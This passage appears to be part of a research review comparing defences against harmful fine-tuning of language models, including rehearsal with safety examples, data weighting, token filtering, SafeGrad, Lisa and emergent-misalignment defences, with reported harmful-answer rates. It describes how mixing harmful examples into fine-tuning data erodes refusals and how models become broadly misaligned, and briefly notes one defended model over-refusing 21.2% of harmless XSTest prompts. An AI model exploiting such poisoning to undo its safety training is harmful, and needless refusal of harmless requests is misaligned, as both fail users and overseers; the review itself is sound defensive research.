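The Bayesian Data Scheduler combines SEAL's weighting with rehearsal. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat the weight of each user example as unknown and use noisy gradient steps to sample plausible values. Apart from the noise and an optional prior, they update the weights in the same way as the version of SEAL that needs less compute.

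The method differs in two practical ways. It has no cut-off, so doubtful examples keep a small weight instead of being removed. The model trained alongside the weights is also the final model, so it learns from the safety examples throughout training. Those examples are harmful prompts with safe answers from an expanded version of BeaverTails.

Hu and colleagues tested each part separately on Llama 2 7B. They used 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 user examples from SST-2, and replaced 30% of the user examples with harmful ones.

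| Training | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no safety examples | 78.1% | 93.81% |
| Safety examples, no weights | 11.2% | 93.69% |
| Both | 1.2% | 93.32% |

Weighting failed without safety examples because nothing made the harmful data harder for the model to fit. Plain rehearsal at a 50% mixing ratio removed most of the harm, and weighting removed most of what remained. With 10% harmful data, the full method kept harmful answers below 2% with only 100 safety examples.

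The weighting is sensitive to its settings. A softmax compares each example's loss with the average. Replacing it with a sigmoid, which lowers every weight, raised harmful answers to 16.7%. Several bell-shaped priors on the weights gave about 20%. These rates came from tests with only 10% harmful data, so badly chosen settings can be worse than no weighting.

The finished model fully refused 21.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the base model's limited understanding of language, but they don't give the rate for plain rehearsal, so the safety examples could equally be the cause.

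Shen and colleagues' comparison with DSIR shows why the reference dataset must suit the selection method. DSIR keeps user examples whose wording resembles the reference dataset. With SlimOrca as the reference, it improved Llama 3's safety slightly. With harmful prompts and safe answers as the reference, it raised the rate of harmful answers on SST-2 to 56.1%, compared with 33.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. DSIR probably kept the harmful examples because their wording is closer to the reference prompts than that of SST-2's film reviews.

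### Removing tokens instead of examples

A harmless answer may contain a few words that weaken refusals, and a filter for whole examples must keep or discard all of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, score each token separately. Their method, TOSS, isn't bilevel. It trains one reference model on harmful answers and another on good task data, then gives each token y in the user's answers the score

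$$S(y) = \log p_{\text{harm}}(y) - \log p_{\text{task}}(y)$$

A high score means the token is more typical of harmful answers than of the task. The highest-scoring 10% of tokens stay in the text but don't count towards the training loss. A refined version, TOSS-Pro, adds the user examples with the highest-scoring tokens to the harmful reference data and repeats the process.

The table gives win rates on SEAL's main dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge.

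| Method | Llama 3, HEx-PHI | Llama 3, task | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Llama 2, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens removed | 65.03 | 47.97 | 49.16 | 52.74 |
| Rehearsal | 64.63 | 50.47 | 51.34 | 53.10 |
| SEAL | 68.83 | 57.41 | 50.33 | 52.51 |
| TOSS | 87.54 | 68.37 | 69.90 | 57.29 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.79 | 68.85 | 74.43 | 60.73 |

SEAL's result for Llama 3 was almost the same as in the original paper, but for Llama 2 it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison puts SEAL at a disadvantage. Every selection method discarded 10% of the data, but about 20% of the examples were harmful, so at least half of the harmful examples remained. TOSS also had an advantage over SEAL because its harmful reference data came from the same Anthropic collection as the harmful user data. Li and colleagues report that TOSS kept its lead at other discard rates.

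A model can have a high win rate and still be unsafe, because a win rate only measures whether it is safer than another model. In a test with a kind of harm missing from the reference data, TOSS had a win rate of 90.80 on HEx-PHI against a very unsafe model, but its attack success rate (ASR) was still 53.03%, compared with 87.57% for ordinary fine-tuning. The true ASR may be lower, because the test detected refusals by looking for standard phrases, and some TOSS models refuse in unusual words, such as "Oh no, little one!"

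TOSS can also fail when its reference model has too few harmful examples. With about 1,300 examples, Llama 2's win rate on HEx-PHI was about 70. It fell to 55.96 with 1,000 examples and to 43.81 with 500, which is worse than no selection. Two rounds of refinement raised all three win rates to about 74.

### What the methods need and cost

| Method | What it selects or weights | Reference data | Extra computing |
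|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Whole user examples | 112,000 general instructions, used only for ranking | 14 to 20 hours to train the selector, compared with 16 for ordinary fine-tuning |
| Safety at One Shot | One safety example | 256 candidate refusals | About a minute for the repair, apparently excluding the search |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | Whole user examples | 1,000 safety examples, also used for training | 2.04 minutes per epoch instead of 2.01 |
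| TOSS | Tokens in user answers | Harmful examples and good task examples | Two LoRA reference models and a scoring pass with each |

SEAL's selector takes a lot of compute, but a developer can reuse the filtered data for other models. The scheduler's reported overhead is surprisingly small, given that each training step also processes a batch of safety examples.

Three of these methods select user data, which is useful mainly when those data may be harmful. Only the one-shot method helps a developer who trusts the user data and wants better safety examples, and it selects those examples for repair rather than ordinary rehearsal. Nobody appears to have used bilevel selection to choose a few hundred safety examples for ordinary rehearsal and compared them with randomly chosen refusals. A test of this should also include the safety adaptation score from DataRx, which needs no selector training.

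## Do weak safety examples explain the reported failures?

Weak safety examples explain some failures of rehearsal, but probably not the most commonly reported one, which tends to occur when a large part of the user's data is harmful. Researchers have prevented that failure without changing the safety examples.

### A hypothesis that can fail

Rehearsal counts as a failure here if it leaves a model less safe than fine-tuning with no safety examples does, or if it helps but still leaves the model less safe than it was before fine-tuning. To show that weak examples caused a failure, an experimenter has to replace them with the same number of better ones, keep the model, task data and training method fixed, and see the failure disappear. If the failure remains, something else caused it. The number has to stay the same because extra examples also give the safety loss more weight.

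Few papers change only the safety examples to see whether the failure goes away. More papers keep the examples and change something else. If that removes the failure, the examples were good enough under the new conditions. Better examples might have removed it under the original conditions too, so this result is evidence against weak examples as the cause but doesn't rule them out.

### A swap of examples in emergent misalignment

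*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly on a different kind of harm, emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in many areas after training on narrow bad data. For example, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may later suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question.

The team fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about one subject (code, law, medicine or security). They then asked the models eight general questions, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

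The safety examples came from the harmless part of the WildGuardMix dataset, so most were helpful answers to ordinary requests. The team interleaved them, spreading them evenly through the training data. In one version, they picked the examples at random. In another, they picked examples to which misaligned models assign a much lower probability than an aligned model does.

To do this, they first trained several misaligned models on subjects other than the one under test. A model's loss L on an example d is the average of −log p over the tokens of the answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. With L̄_mis for the average loss of the misaligned models and L_al for that of the aligned model, the selection score is

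$$s(d) = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps short answers with a tiny loss from dominating the ranking. The paper calls the score a perplexity gap, where perplexity is the exponential of the loss. By the gradient formula, an example with a high score barely affects the aligned model but has a large effect once the model drifts towards misalignment.

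Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and training on them made answers to general questions less coherent. The final version therefore drops any answer that has a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words.

The table gives averages over the four subjects, with 5% extra data in the four rows that use safe examples. "Narrow task" is the share of misaligned answers on the subject of the training data. Kaczér and colleagues want this to stay high, as a sign that the model can still learn what the user's data teach with the defence in place.

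| Defence | 7B, misaligned | 7B, incoherent | 7B, narrow task | 32B, misaligned | 32B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 7.7% |
| Random safe examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Selected examples | 2.3% | 17.0% | 36.4% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Selected examples, refusals removed | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
| Random requests, model's own answers | 2.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
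| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| Hidden-state penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | – | – |

Randomly chosen examples removed most of the misalignment. Selecting examples with refusals excluded halved the remainder in the smaller model but made almost no difference in the larger one, where selecting with refusals included did worse than random selection. These are single runs, so the gap between 5.2% and 4.5% is only weak evidence of a real difference.

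For the larger model, the number of safety examples mattered more than how they were chosen. Increasing the random examples from 5% to 20% of the user's data cut the model's misalignment from 5.2% to 1.6%. With only 1% extra data, the smaller model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, whether the examples were random or selected.

The coherence results support the hypothesis more clearly. With 20% random examples, the smaller model's answers were incoherent 29.6% of the time, compared with 18.1% with no defence. Changing only the examples removed this failure. The rate fell to 12.8% with selected examples without refusals, and to 14.5% with random requests paired with the model's own answers. The larger model did not have this problem.

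### What the other defences cost

The divergence penalty and the persona vector prevented misalignment at least as well as safe examples, but they also interfered with learning. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average hidden states when it answers under an "evil" instruction and under a helpful one. Kaczér and colleagues add this vector to the hidden states during training, so that the weights need to change less to produce the bad behaviour. They remove the vector after training. An inoculation prompt is meant to do the same with a sentence in the instructions.

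With the divergence penalty, the smaller model couldn't learn arithmetic with redefined operators, such as a plus sign that means "multiply". It scored 0% to 1%, compared with 30% to 38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty didn't lower the score on a more realistic task, reading questions in Faroese, where the result was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without.

The persona vector sharply reduced accuracy in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 66% to 91%. Accuracy fell to 38% with the vector at the strength that had worked best elsewhere, but reached 91% with 5% safe examples.

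### Rehearsal as a baseline

Most reports of rehearsal failing come from papers that propose something else and include rehearsal, often under the name SafeInstruct, or Lisa for comparison. Four of them give enough detail for a partial audit:

- Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, propose Refusal-Teacher, in which a safety-trained model filters the user's data and guides the fine-tuning of a base model.
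- Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, remove the part of each training step that conflicts with safety.
- Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, propose Buffer-and-Reinforce. It attaches an adapter that makes the model unsafe during fine-tuning, so that harmful examples have little left to teach, and then takes the adapter off and adds one trained on refusals.
- Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, offer a toolkit for comparing defences and use it to test Lisa.

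| Experiment | Safety examples given to the baseline | Number | Share of refusals | Test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-Teacher | BeaverTails requests with refusals, Alpaca requests with helpful answers | Unclear | Half of the pool | BeaverTails | Beaver-Dam-7B |
| SafeGrad | An expanded version of BeaverTails | 100 | Not reported | BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3 |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce | A pool of refusals from research on adversarial training (LAT) and helpful Alpaca answers | 100 | Not reported | BeaverTails | Beaver-Dam-7B |
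| SafeTuneBed | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported | AdvBench and the list from Qi and colleagues | Refusal phrases, GPT-4o-mini |

The next table shows the share of harmful answers in the first three experiments, by the share of harmful examples in the user's data. Each experiment used 1,000 user examples.

| Experiment and model | Method | 0% harmful | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
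| Refusal-Teacher, Llama 3 base, aligned first | No defence | 2.2% | 16.2% | 57.3% | 71.3% |
| | Rehearsal | 1.0% | 6.4% | 30.9% | 53.7% |
| | Lisa | 1.4% | 5.3% | 25.9% | 49.2% |
| SafeGrad, Gemma 3 4B | No defence | – | 51.0% | 53.8% (at 25%) | – |
| | Rehearsal | – | 16.7% | 37.5% (at 25%) | – |
| | Lisa | – | 26.8% | 44.5% (at 25%) | – |
| Buffer-and-Reinforce, Llama 3 8B Instruct | No defence | 33.0% | 75.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% |
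| | Rehearsal | 7.9% | 19.6% | 50.5% | 66.3% |
| | Lisa | 14.7% | 29.9% | 49.9% | 64.0% |

In the first two experiments, the safety examples, the harmful user data and the test prompts all came from BeaverTails. That overlap should favour rehearsal, so a mismatch between the safety examples and the test is unlikely to explain these failures. In the third, only the safety examples came from elsewhere, which puts rehearsal at a disadvantage, but it failed in much the same way as in the first two.

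### Outnumbered examples

In the Buffer-and-Reinforce experiment, 19.2% of Llama 3's answers were harmful before any fine-tuning. With 100 safety examples, the rate was 7.9% after training on harmless data and 74.0% when all the user data were harmful. The safety examples came from the same source throughout, but the share of harmful user data increased.

Under the earlier rule for prompts with conflicting answers, a model should refuse in proportion to the weight on the refusals. With 100 refusals and h harmful examples, it should comply with h/(h + 100) of harmful requests. The table compares this prediction with the harmful answers given with rehearsal, as a fraction of the harmful answers given without any defence.

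| Harmful examples | Predicted | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | – | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 26% | 33% |
| 150 | 60% | – | 46% |
| 200 | 67% | – | 60% |
| 250 | 71% | – | 70% |
| 300 | 75% | 64% | – |
| 500 | 83% | 82% | – |
| 1,000 | 91% | 91% | – |

Rehearsal does better than the rule predicts when there are few harmful examples, probably because the model starts out refusing. As the number of harmful examples grows, the results approach the prediction. The close match must be partly luck, since the rule assumes identical prompts, training to the exact optimum and 100 safety examples that are all refusals. Still, the same pattern appears with different models, safety data and judges, which suggests the balance between harmful and safe examples accounts for most of the breakdown.

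The effect of dataset size fits this account. Ham, Jang and colleagues kept the harmful share at 10% and found that, with rehearsal, 21.5% of answers were harmful for 1,000 user examples and 19.0% for 2,500. They set the safety data at 10% of the user data, so the balance presumably stayed the same.

Ham, Choi and colleagues ran a reverse test by filtering the user's data before training. When half the data was harmful, filtering cut the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning with rehearsal from 53.7% to 1.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the filtered data gave 1.5%, so rehearsal made little difference once the data was filtered. This was an easy test for the filter, because the team had trained it on BeaverTails, the source of the harmful data.

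More safety examples also helped. When the same team trained a base model on 1,000 safety examples together with 1,000 user examples, half of them harmful, 15.7% of the model's answers were harmful. When they trained it on 1,000 safety examples first and the user data afterwards, 79.8% were harmful.

### Baselines with less data

Some of rehearsal's poor results come from an unequal comparison. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Buffer-and-Reinforce reduced harmful answers to 8.4%, compared with 21.5% for rehearsal. But rehearsal used 100 safety examples, while Buffer-and-Reinforce trained one adapter on 5,000 harmful examples and the other on 5,000 safety examples, half of them for harmful requests.

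Ham, Jang and colleagues also tried their method with only 100 examples for each adapter, and harmful answers rose to 20.8%. With the same amount of data as rehearsal, the new method was hardly safer, although its mathematics accuracy was about six points higher. They didn't try rehearsal with thousands of examples.

The same paper comes closest in this group to swapping safety data. The team trained both adapters on each of four datasets in turn, and the final rate of harmful answers was 8.4% with LAT, 11.9% with a set based on AdvBench, 13.5% with BeaverTails and 14.1% with PKU-SafeRLHF. The choice of dataset affected this rate, but far less than the share of harmful user data affects rehearsal. Each swap changed the harmful training answers as well as the refusals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safety examples.

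### The same examples with a different update

SafeGrad corrects the task gradient much as A-GEM does. If the task gradient g_task and the safety gradient g_safe point in opposing directions, it replaces the first with

$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

and then adds the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine between the two gradients and found 0.02 for harmless user data, −0.05 when a quarter was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. So the conflict came from the harmful data and hardly existed without them.

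With 20% harmful data and 100 safety examples, ordinary rehearsal resulted in 32.7% harmful answers. SafeGrad resulted in 11.7% when it trained on the written safe answers, and 4.4% when it matched the starting model's probabilities instead. The correction may not explain all of the improvement, because SafeGrad also draws a separate batch of safety examples at every step and gives their loss the same weight as the task loss. In ordinary rehearsal, pooling 100 safety examples with 1,000 user examples makes λ only 0.1. Yi and colleagues didn't test rehearsal at ten times that weight without the correction.

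One result does suggest that the written answers were a problem. With only ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, 31.5% of responses were harmful after training on the written answers, compared with 4.6% after training to match the starting model's probabilities on the same examples. With so few examples, those probabilities were evidently a better training target than the written answers. By 100 examples, the two methods gave comparable results.

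### Lisa's settings and its safety data

Lisa's results depend heavily on ρ, the strength of the term that keeps the weights near their previous values. Ham, Jang and colleagues tried several values of ρ with 10% harmful data. The share of harmful answers was 73.6% with ρ at 0.01 (almost as high as with no defence), 55.8% at 1 and 26.8% at 10. Testing Lisa at only one poor setting could easily make it look ineffective.

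Hossain and colleagues kept ρ at 1 throughout. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on seven tasks, with 0%, 5% or 30% harmful data. After training on harmless data, plain LoRA had an attack success rate of 12% to 25% on AdvBench, while Lisa's reached 39%. With 30% harmful data mixed into Alpaca, Lisa had the lower rate, at 18.6% compared with 38.5% for LoRA.

A low ρ might explain why Lisa protects poorly, but not why it makes a model less safe than no defence. Weak safety examples could explain both. As calculated earlier, if a fraction q of the safety answers comply with the request, training moves the refusal probability towards 1 − q, whether it starts above or below that value. Such data would make a model less safe if it already refuses more often than 1 − q, as Llama 2 does after harmless training, and safer if harmful data have pushed its refusal probability below 1 − q.

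The original Lisa experiments used BeaverTails answers labelled safe. If Hossain and colleagues did the same, replacing those answers with refusals might remove the failure they reported. That would fit with Alssum and colleagues' results, which were better when they used Lisa with refusals.

How Hossain and colleagues count successful attacks may account for part of the increase. They count any answer that lacks a phrase from a fixed list, which includes "Hello!", even if the answer is harmless. But GPT-4o-mini's harmfulness scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, were also higher for Lisa, up to 3.04 compared with 2.64 for the other methods. The phrase list therefore can't be the whole explanation.

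### Learning rate, starting safety and optimizer settings

Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *DataRx* that a low learning rate or a strongly aligned model can hide the damage from ordinary task data. But the learning rate does not appear in the simplified balance p = 1 − g/λ, because it scales the push from the task data and the pull from the safety examples equally. It determines how quickly the model moves and how much damage there is to repair, but not where the two forces balance.

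The evidence is consistent for the best-documented failure. In DataRx, Llama 3 was less safe after fine-tuning with randomly chosen BeaverTails examples than with no safety data. The same happened in GR-SAP at a hundredth of the learning rate.

Whether an ASR counts as a failure depends on how safe the model was before fine-tuning. Mistral already answered many harmful requests, so an ASR that would mean a serious loss of safety for Llama 3 could be an improvement for Mistral. The starting point also matters in Buffer-and-Reinforce. At a harmful share of 10%, rehearsal's ASR of 19.6% is well above the new method's 8.1%, but almost the same as Llama 3's ASR before fine-tuning.

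In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that optimizer settings explain the failures. They fine-tuned Llama models on harmless instruction data and reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without any safety examples, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. They also found that keeping a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out abrupt changes, preserved safety better than methods that need extra safety data.

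If good training settings prevent most of the damage, rehearsal has little left to repair, which might be why Shen and colleagues, who developed SEAL, saw no advantage from rehearsal on harmless data. This can't explain the breakdown under harmful data, because Kim and colleagues studied harmless data. Their unsafe-answer rates also come from keyword matching.

Differences between judges explain even less. They make it risky to compare 16.7% in one paper with 19.6% in another, but each paper uses the same judge for all its methods and mixtures, so they can't explain a rise from 7.9% to 74.0% within one experiment. Ordinary noise between runs can't explain that rise either.

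### Sorting the failures

"Unexplained" in the table means that weak examples don't account for the failure, even where another cause does.

| Reported failure | Do weak examples explain it? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random BeaverTails examples make Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 less safe | Explained | Aegis examples at the same mixing ratio make them safer |
| General safety examples don't prevent context confusion | Explained | A few dozen examples from the affected area do |
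| Random safe examples make a 7B model less coherent | Explained | Selected or self-written answers remove the problem |
| Random safe examples leave some emergent misalignment | Partly explained | Selection helps the 7B model but hardly the 32B model |
| Ten written answers protect poorly in SafeGrad | Partly explained | A different signal on the same examples works, and so do more examples |
| Rehearsal breaks down when much of the user data is harmful | Unexplained | Filtering the user data removes the failure, and the harmful share predicts its size |
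| Lisa protects poorly with 10% harmful data | Unexplained | Raising ρ removes most of the failure |
| Lisa makes Llama 2 less safe on harmless data | Untested | Nobody has replaced its safety data |
| Rehearsal gives no advantage on harmless data in SEAL | Untested | Shen and colleagues give no figures |

The breakdown under harmful data still needs a direct test. An experimenter could repeat the Buffer-and-Reinforce baseline with three sets of 100 refusals, one chosen by the safety adaptation score, one chosen at random and one in the style of the harmful data, and test each set at harmful shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. If all three sets left about half the answers harmful at the 30% share, better examples would not solve the problem. If any set kept the rate of harmful answers near the starting 19%, the conclusion in the table would have to change.
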